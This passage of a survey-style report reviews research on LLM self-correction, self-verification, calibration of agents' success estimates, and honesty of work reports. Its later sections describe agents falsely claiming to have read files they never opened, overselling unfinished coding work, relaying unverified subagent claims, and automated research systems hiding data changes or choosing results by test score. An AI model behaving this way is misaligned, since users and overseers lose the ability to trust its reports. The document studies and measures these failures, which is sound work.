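| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-checking failed mostly because GPT-4 rejected good answers. In a separate test of its judgment, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. On Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected almost every plan, including 100 of the 103 correct ones. Its verdicts were still 79.6% accurate because 79.4% of the plans were wrong. Self-checking helped only on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans.

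Little of the gain from the program depended on GPT-4 learning from its mistakes, as the last column of the table shows. When Stechly and colleagues repeated the same prompt with no record of earlier attempts, the program still found a correct answer about as often. Blocksworld was again an exception, with success rising from 60% to 87% when the program also identified the first faulty step. The same detail didn't help on Mystery Blocksworld, so a model can't always repair an error even when told where it is.

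*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research published up to May 2024. It found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. It concluded that the main obstacle was producing reliable feedback, since models could often improve an answer once they had such feedback. The exceptions were tasks whose answers were unusually easy to check. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name as a separate question. A model can check the figures in a market analysis this way, but not the judgment that connects them.

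### Models that backtrack while they reason

Most of these experiments used models that answered fairly directly and were then asked to review their answers. Developers have since trained models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, to reason at length before answering. These models often write "wait" partway through a solution and try something else, so much of their self-correction happens within a single response.

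Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't apply it. He placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. In the simplest case, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. A model that corrects the user but continues from its own identical mistake evidently knows enough to correct it. Tsui measures this "blind spot" as

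$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. This raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, nearly matching DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model. Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot, or even did better with errors in their own answers.

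Training data probably explains much of the difference. Tsui counted words and phrases such as "wait" and "hold on" in training examples. The typical example had none in ordinary datasets, but 30 in one large reasoning dataset and 170 in another. Training a small Llama model on just 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

These percentages describe planted errors, many of them easy to correct. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he showed the models these errors as a user's, they corrected only 4.3–10.8%. He treats this as the minimum share that the models had the knowledge to catch, and they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The main tests also contained only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

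In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what reasoning models do after they reach an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to find every place where a solution stated a possible answer. They then compared each answer with the next one in the same solution.

More than 90% of the models' reflections after a first answer left that answer unchanged, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These reflections took up 16.8–47.8% of the text, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which they got wrong more often.

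This is still an improvement on the 2023 results, since further checking raised accuracy instead of lowering it. The 2% figure also understates how often models fix their mistakes, because it includes reflections on answers that were already right. Kang and colleagues also counted only corrections made after the first complete answer. If a model makes a mistake in the third line of a solution and corrects it in the fifth, the correction isn't counted, because the first answer is already right.

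They also found that training a model on examples with a lot of checking can make it more accurate without making it much better at correcting finished answers. They trained two small models on correct solutions, cutting some off after the first statement of the answer and others after the sixth. Models trained on the longer solutions were 4.05 points more accurate on average. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from getting the first answer right more often and 0.3 came from later corrections.

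Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better correction. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models were less accurate when they reasoned for longer while correcting themselves. This is a correlation, and harder problems may cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

### The generation–verification gap

A model can sometimes benefit from checking its work even if it can't repair anything. It can produce several answers, judge each one and keep those it accepts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation–verification gap as the resulting rise in average quality:

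$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average quality of model $f$'s answers. The other term is the same average with more weight given to the answers that checker $g$ scores highly. When a model judges its own answers, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the formula is easier to read. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's answers to a question are right, and the model accepts right answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$. The gap is then

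$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b} - q.$$

A model might check 100 of its own answers, 40 of which are right. If it accepts 30 of the right answers and 20 of the 60 wrong ones, then 30 of the 50 it keeps are right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 points. If the model accepted three-quarters of both kinds, the gap would be zero, even if it explained its verdicts carefully. A positive gap also requires a mix of right and wrong answers, because filtering can't improve the accuracy of a set that is all right or all wrong.

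The gap should be positive when checking an answer uses information that the model didn't fully use to produce it, such as the rule that no digit may repeat in a Sudoku row. It should be near zero when producing and checking the answer depend on the same knowledge. For example, a model that recalls the wrong year for a battle will probably accept that year when it checks.

Song and colleagues had models generate 128 answers to each question and judge each answer once, then filtered the answers using those judgments. On factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41.5% of the time, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing on Sudoku, although a short program could check solutions to these puzzles perfectly. A model can therefore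 gain little from judging its own answers even when the task is easy to check in principle.

The gap also almost disappeared within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the answers those models had accepted. The training added no new information, and the models' answers became less varied, possibly because the models settled on wrong answers to some questions.

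All the main experiments used models without later training in following instructions or reasoning. Among these, models trained with more computing power generally closed more of the gap to a perfect score by filtering their own answers. By contrast, the strongest reasoning models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, probably because they had already checked them while solving the problems. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Searching for phrases is a crude way to detect checking, but the difference is very large.

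### Reviewing in the same context, a fresh one or with another model

If a model overlooks errors because they are in its own answer, showing it the work in a new session might help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song Tae-Eun, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work, including code, technical documents and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. It scored each review with F1, which combines the share of errors the reviewer finds with the share of its reported errors that are real.

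| Review by the same model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, without the earlier conversation | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Separate agent that receives the earlier context | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Only the advantage over a second review in the same session was statistically significant. The first version of the study also reported a clear advantage over a single same-session review, but that result depended on the first of three runs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that the reviewers being compared also differed in whether they could see the original request. A fresh reviewer may be less inclined to defend the work but also less able to tell whether it meets the request.

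*When Does a Second Model Help?* describes a follow-up in which a second round of review lowered performance and increased false complaints by 62%. Even a review in a fresh session did poorly in absolute terms, so the model's limited ability to find the errors seems to matter more than which session it uses.

Several copies of a model can also review one another. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K problems. A single answer was correct 76.7% of the time. Two rounds of debate, which took nine responses per problem, raised accuracy to 83.0%, but taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%. The extra copies helped, but not because they found each other's mistakes.

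The evidence for using a different model to check answers is stronger. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares the gains when models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as larger and smaller versions of Llama 3), and answers from other families. The gains were largest when models checked another family's answers and smallest when they checked their own. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

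Part of this advantage may come from checking weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to see. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with a stronger checker and shrank with a stronger model producing the answers. But the comparison within model families also included weaker models, and the gains there were smaller, so differences in training probably matter too. All the models were open, with at most 72 billion parameters, and every task had a known answer. Neither study shows how much a second model would improve a market analysis.

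### Errors that agents do not notice

Errors are harder to notice in long agent tasks, because an agent can confirm many things about its work without checking the one that matters. In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, an analysis for Turing, a company that sells training and evaluation data, Park (2026) examined 3,600 attempts at 45 difficult command-line tasks. The agents used ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They ran some check of their work in 76.4% of successful attempts and 76.8% of failed ones.

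Agents may have checked more on harder tasks, so this doesn't prove that checking was useless. But in 65.4% of the failures that Park attributes to the agents, the agent ran its own checks, read them as passing and declared success, so it had no reason to begin a repair. In one forecasting task, the agent confirmed that its file had 2,400 rows, no missing values and sensible numbers. It never calculated the forecast error, even though the instructions set a limit on it.

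Repeating the same check didn't help either. In another task, the output had to stay the same however the program divided the work. An agent ran the program 100 times and got identical results, but it had divided the work the same way every time. As with tests that share a patch's mistake, the checks were based on the agent's own reading of the task. Park suggests having a separate checker work out the requirements or search for counterexamples, but did not test either idea.

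## Do agents know whether they have succeeded?

An agent that can't fully check its work can still estimate how likely the work is to be right. If these estimates were accurate, a user could review only the work the agent was unsure about and use the rest without checking it. These estimates are separate from the agent's reports of what it did, because an agent can truthfully report that it ran a test and still greatly overestimate the chance that its work is right.

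Researchers can grade an agent's estimate of its own success only if they know whether the work succeeded, so nearly all the evidence comes from tasks scored by an automatic check. The evidence is indirect for tasks without one.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, states a 77% chance of success for each, and succeeds on 22. Its estimates are much too high, so it is poorly calibrated. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the actual success rate. The estimates are also all the same, so they don't help the user find the 78 failures. That requires discrimination, which is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, whatever the average confidence.

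*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual measures. To calculate the calibration error, researchers group similar estimates, find the gap between the average estimate and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This agent's estimates form only one group, so its calibration error is 0.77 − 0.22 = 0.55.

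The Brier score is the average squared distance between each estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. Here it is

$$0.22\,(0.77-1)^2 + 0.78\,(0.77-0)^2 \approx 0.47.$$

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means the estimates separate successes from failures perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than guessing. This agent's estimates are all equal, so its AUROC is 0.5.

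| Estimates on the 100 tasks | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% every time | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 22% every time | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the 22 successes, 70% on the 78 failures | 0.57 | 0.38 | 1 |

An agent that always states 22% is perfectly calibrated and has the best Brier score of the three, but its estimates don't help a user pick out the failures. The agent in the last row has the worst calibration error, but a user who noticed the pattern in its estimates could use them to separate all its successes from its failures.

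*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports a result close to the middle row, for a small coding model that solved 35.6% of a set of Python tasks. After recalibration, estimates based on the probabilities the model gave its own words had a calibration error of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.52. The best method in that comparison had a larger calibration error, 0.04, but an AUROC of 0.78.

### Estimates before, during and after a repair

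*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. Agents running GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the repairs. A separate agent running the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files but couldn't run or change any code.

This agent saw only the issue and the unrepaired code when it gave its estimate before the work. During the work it saw the record so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In another version, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate. The table shows average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

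| Model | Tasks solved | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average is well above the actual success rate. The mistakes were also mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful repairs were below 30%.

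Seeing the finished patch didn't clearly help the models judge whether it was correct. For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the patch did, but the differences were not statistically significant. Claude's AUROC, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.78 for the earlier estimates and from 0.42 to 0.67 for the reviews.

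Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewing agent from what makes the task hard. In one case, a web browser needed support for a new dark-mode setting. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an option it couldn't look up. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a sensible-looking patch, but the patch failed.

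Agents' estimates of their chance of success usually fell as they worked. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. The estimates fell by about as much on successful tasks as on failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points, compared with 38 on the others). Stopping the runs with the lowest estimates would therefore have ended successful and failing repairs at almost the same rate. Gemini was a partial exception, as the AUROC of its estimates rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

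### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one example, a patch that failed had added a single line to a library catalogue program. With the ordinary instructions, the agent approved the patch with 85% confidence. When told to look for bugs, it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and it was only 25% confident that the patch was correct.

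When most patches fail, anything that lowers every estimate will improve calibration, even if it doesn't help identify which patches fail. This seems to be what happened with GPT. Its estimates fell by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones, and its AUROC did not improve. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Looking for bugs may have helped those two models find real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant.

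A simple correction did more for GPT's calibration. Platt scaling replaces each estimate $c$ with

$$c' = \sigma(ac + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $a$ and $b$ are numbers chosen to fit known outcomes. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it cut the calibration error to 0.01. As long as $a$ is positive, this correction keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can remove a general excess of confidence but can't move a bad patch below a good one. For GPT that was enough, because looking for bugs hadn't improved the order either. Rescaling would probably fix the average level for Gemini and Claude as well, but it couldn't reproduce any improvement in which patches they doubted.

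Rescaling also needs a batch of similar work whose outcomes are already known, while a prompt to look for faults does not. For market analyses, someone would first have to judge that batch by hand.

Agreement between models was a poor sign that their predictions were right. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction (pass or fail) on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

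In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT solved more of the tasks, so its higher rating of its own patches may reflect their quality rather than favouritism.

### If some of the tests were wrong

The success rates in this study come from SWE-bench Pro's tests, and OpenAI later judged about 30% of that benchmark's tasks broken. Some patches counted as failures may therefore have been correct.

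Suppose, as an upper limit, that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and that each wrongly failed a correct patch. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude, and the gaps between these rates and the agents' estimates after the work would shrink to about 8, 25 and 4 points.

This is a bound, not an estimate, because it assumes the agents solved every broken task but at most half of the sound ones. If they solved both kinds at the same rate, the gaps would be about 23, 46 and 22 points. Some broken tasks also have tests that are too weak, which would make the true gaps wider.

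Wrongly failed patches would also make discrimination look worse than it was, because some successes would be counted as failures. But even in the extreme case, AUROC after the work would rise only to about 0.65 for GPT, 0.52 for Gemini and 0.59 for Claude, assuming the reviewing agents were as confident about the wrongly failed patches as about the ones that passed. Faulty tests could therefore explain much of the overconfidence, but they don't explain the weak discrimination well.

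Better models could make the overconfidence disappear in a similar way. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks has since risen above 80%. A model that solves 80% of tasks and still estimates its chance of success at about 75% each time would look well calibrated, but would be no better at telling which tasks it had failed.

### Overconfidence on other tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models overestimated less, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

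In another experiment, models could accept or decline each of nine paid contracts, offered one after another. A solved task earned $1 and a failed one cost $1. Each model could solve half of the tasks it was offered, so it would earn nothing on average by accepting everything, and 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only the tasks it could solve. Models could see the results of the contracts they had already accepted.

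By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose even though its AUROC had not improved. Accepting a random half would have earned nothing, so the model must already have had some ability to distinguish tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail, which it began to use once it became more cautious. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the losses came mainly from bad estimates.

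Barkan and colleagues also had ten models state their confidence after every action on SWE-bench Verified problems. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned about each problem. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

Confidence rose in this study but fell in Kaddour and colleagues' study, which seems to be a conflict. However, Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent and told it to look for signs of confusion. Either difference could have affected the results.

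*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on simulated shopping, household tasks in a text game and copies of real websites. Across five benchmarks and three ways of asking for confidence, calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, and GPT-5.1's confidence was too high throughout. Matsnev concludes that such confidence estimates can be useful for ranking work, but not as probabilities unless they are recalibrated.

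An agent's confidence can separate successes from failures well and still do no better than a count of its steps, which a user can get without asking the agent. When Matsnev combined an agent's confidence across all its steps on the household tasks, AUROC reached 0.90–0.96. A score based only on the number of steps reached 0.96–0.99, because failed attempts took more steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues likewise found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

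### Where final confidence is more useful

The best evidence that agents can recognise failure comes from web research. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on difficult questions with known answers. Confidence at the final step distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.85, but the models were overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.34. Halfway through the task, no measure of confidence had an average AUROC above 0.60.

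Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of attempts, so an estimate made halfway through may be based on a line of search that the agent is about to abandon.

An AUROC of 0.85 is much higher than anything Kaddour and colleagues found, perhaps because these agents had better evidence when they stopped. In one question, the agent has to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Once it has a candidate, it can check each clue, and if it never finds a candidate, it has good reason to doubt its answer. An agent that can only read a patch has less evidence. On command-line tasks, where agents could run programs, AUROC at completion was 0.79–0.87. This fits the explanation, but the studies also used different models and asked agents about their success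 in different ways.

Part of the 0.85 could also come from recognising hard questions. An agent that is unsure about every hard question and confident about every easy one will get a high AUROC, even if it can't tell a good attempt at a question from a bad one.

### Training on the final outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tried to train an agent by rewarding it for predicting whether its whole attempt would succeed, and to find out what it learned. Earlier methods rewarded a model for judging whether its current answer or step was correct.

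The agent, a small Qwen model, states a confidence $c$ at every step. When the attempt ends, each step gets a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c$ equals $p$. Overstating or understating the chance of success therefore lowers the reward.

Confidence can rank steps correctly because some tasks are easier, because an attempt is going well, or because the attempt is nearly over. To separate these effects, Hathidara compared average confidence between tasks, successful and failed attempts at the same task, and attempts at the same step. On recorded attempts in three environments, training raised AUROC from near chance to 0.68–0.85. The controls were needed because a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79–0.86.

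In live household tasks, four versions of the training cut calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Average confidence fell from about 48% to 8–16%, and only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning that success was rare, as with the example agent that always states 22%.

The agent's confidence also became better at distinguishing success from failure. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

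However, the gain was mostly in recognising which tasks the agent would fail. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59–0.66 after, with no significant improvement. In a second text game, early estimates became better at separating good attempts from bad ones, but this advantage faded over the full attempt. Hathidara ran each version of the household training only once, so small differences between versions mean little.

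A user with one finished market analysis needs to know whether it failed. An agent that has learned only which jobs are hard can warn that such analyses often fail, but it can't determine whether this one did. The training also requires a known outcome for every attempt, which market analysis lacks. Hathidara trained and tested the agent in the same environment each time, so it is unclear whether the skill would carry over from checkable tasks to those without known outcomes.

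### Deciding what a person should read

An agent that is calibrated but can't discriminate can still help a user plan. If it always gives itself a 22% chance of being right and is right 22% of the time, the user knows to check everything or give the job to someone else. If an agent discriminates but is overconfident, a user with time to read only 20 of 100 reports can read the 20 with the lowest estimates, but still won't know whether the other 80 are good enough to use.

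If an agent had both skills, a user could set a threshold for which reports to read. If reading a report costs $50 and an unnoticed mistake costs $500, reading is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 10%, so the user should read every report that the agent estimates is less than 90% likely to be correct. If the agent were overconfident, the user would skip too many reports that contain mistakes.

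How much reading this saves depends on how well the warnings separate wrong work from right work. Suppose 65 of 100 patches are wrong, as in GPT's case, and a warning flags 58% of the wrong ones and 42% of the right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.58. A person who read only the flagged patches would read about 52, and 57% of the unread ones would be wrong. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, about 62% of attempts failed. Flagging attempts with final confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged attempts were failures. At those rates, a person would read about 54 of every 100 answers, and about a third of the rest would be wrong.

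When a result is doubtful, the task can be retried before a person is asked to check it. Li and colleagues also tried restarting the task when the agent's final confidence was low, up to ten attempts in all. For a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than having the agent reconsider whenever its confidence dropped midway.

Low confidence may also mean that the request was unclear, in which case the agent should ask a question before starting. Matsnev had agents state separately how complete the request was and how confident they were in their next action. The agents became better at asking for missing details, but average task success fell slightly, from 28.6% with a single confidence estimate to 27.0%. In some failed attempts, the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on what to do next.

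## How often do agents report work they did not do?

Suppose a client asks an agent to read 60 customer interviews and write a market analysis based on them. If the agent reads only 20, it has stopped early. If it reads all 60, misjudges what customers want, and believes its analysis is right, it is overconfident, like the agents that gave failed patches a high chance of success. If it reads 20 and reports that it read all 60, it has overclaimed, meaning that it reported work that its own record shows it did not do.

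An agent that reads 20 of 60 interviews and admits it has stopped early but has not overclaimed, and the client can send it back to read the rest. If the agent claims to have read all 60, the client has no reason to send it back. But overclaiming is easier to detect than a poor analysis. A log of the files the agent opened can show that it never read 40 of the interviews, even if no program can judge what it wrote about the other 20.

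### File reviews compared with the record

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used such records to build a test called OverclaimBench. Each of its five tasks requires a one-page report on a collection of 100 to 519 files. Three tasks involve reviewing code, for example to decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are checking a set of mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from its backlog.

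Agents running each of twelve models attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The instructions asked agents to describe the scope of their review and did not pressure them to exaggerate it. A program searched the record of each run and counted a file as read if at least one line found only in that file had reached the model. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had and hadn't read.

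The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each collection, such as full card numbers stored by a billing service. The last column of the table shows how often agents failed to report these defects.

| Outcome | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | – | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 13.3% | 19.6% | 76.8% |
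| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent gave a misleading report, either claiming a full review or not mentioning the unread files. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In another, GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had never opened 85 of them. In one incomplete review, Claude Opus 5 accurately reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the main group it had left unread.

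The test can count partial reading as a complete review, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines. But skipping files can be sensible. Someone planning a team's next few weeks, for example, might not need to read old requests. The 67.9% therefore includes some reasonable shortcuts as well as neglected work, though a claim to have read every file is false in either case.

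Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read something from every file. Much of this difference came from the files they left unread. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted to gaps in their review missed even more defects, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot.

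These rates describe long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Errors by the grading model are a smaller concern, because when it judged each incomplete review eight more times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases.

### Dividing the reading among subagents

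Some agents can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the work. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on the same tasks, 600 times with subagents required and 600 times with them prohibited. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files read from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%.

But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8% with delegation. The increase was in the Claude models. The GPT models were above 90% with or without delegation. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty.

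The share of all runs that ended in a misleading report still fell, from 46% to about 31%, because incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. The remaining incomplete reviews may also have had smaller gaps, which are easier to overlook.

A main agent may also repeat a subagent's false claim without seeing the record that contradicts it. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's testing and risks, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

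### Misreported success in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang et al., 2026) found much lower rates in ordinary use. The study, by the research organisation Transluce, covered about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model used a rubric to look for overselling, which includes calling unfinished work done, overstating certainty and hiding errors.

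Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of the Transluce sessions. A case was severe if it was flagrant (for example, the agent persisted in it) or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into use. The researchers designed the rubric mainly to avoid false alarms in this category, so they may have missed some cases.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), another study of SWE-chat, used a much lower threshold. It sampled 435 reports, each from a different session, and compared every claim about the work with the record. In 37.2% of the reports, at least one claim was false or unsupported.

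| Study | Setting | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Long file reviews | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Long file reviews | All reviews with a misleading report | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | SWE-chat | Reports with any false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Zhang | SWE-chat | Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |
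| Zhang | Transluce's own sessions | Sessions with severe overselling | 0.1% |

The 80.4% rate from OverclaimBench covers only runs in which the agent left work undone and so had something to disclose, while the 1.8% rate from SWE-chat covers all sessions, including those where the agent finished the job. Across all OverclaimBench runs, the rate is 54.6%, still about 30 times the SWE-chat rate.

The threshold probably explains most of the remaining gap. Both 37.2% and 1.8% describe SWE-chat sessions, so the difference between them can't come from comparing a benchmark with real use. The task also matters, since few coding requests involve reading hundreds of files, and a user who runs the program may soon discover that a claim of success is false.

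Much of the 37.2% is probably overconfidence rather than overclaiming. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. About 69% overstated what the work achieved, while only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken. In one typical case, an agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. It had made the edit, but the page still requested only 100 results. A clearer case of overclaiming was an agent that listed a button among the places where it had added a tooltip, although it had added only supporting code there. False claims that users challenged may differ from those that nobody noticed.

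Correcting these reports took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. Checking them automatically may take less effort. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report, the record of the work that preceded it, and instructions based on the kinds of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. When they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. A client could use this method to check a market analysis for invented sources or interviews the agent never read, but not to check whether its recommendation was sound.

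Developers also audit their own models for this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding sessions. These assessments would be comparable with the rates above only if they used similar tasks, denominators and thresholds.

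### Undisclosed data and selected results in research

A research paper describes only a small part of the work behind it, so readers may be unable to tell when its account is misleading. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write them up. To keep the systems from relying on published answers, the researchers invented a task in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

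In one experiment, researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would show that something was wrong. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97.5% in another. Neither it nor Agent Laboratory, the other system tested, had looked at the test answers during training. But The AI Scientist v2 had sometimes used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

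Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems choose which results to report. They gave each system five versions of a project, ranked by their results on the training and validation data, which researchers use to develop a method. They then swapped the test scores so that the lowest-ranked version had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that version before the swap, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing results by their test scores makes a method look better than it is, because some high scores are due to luck.

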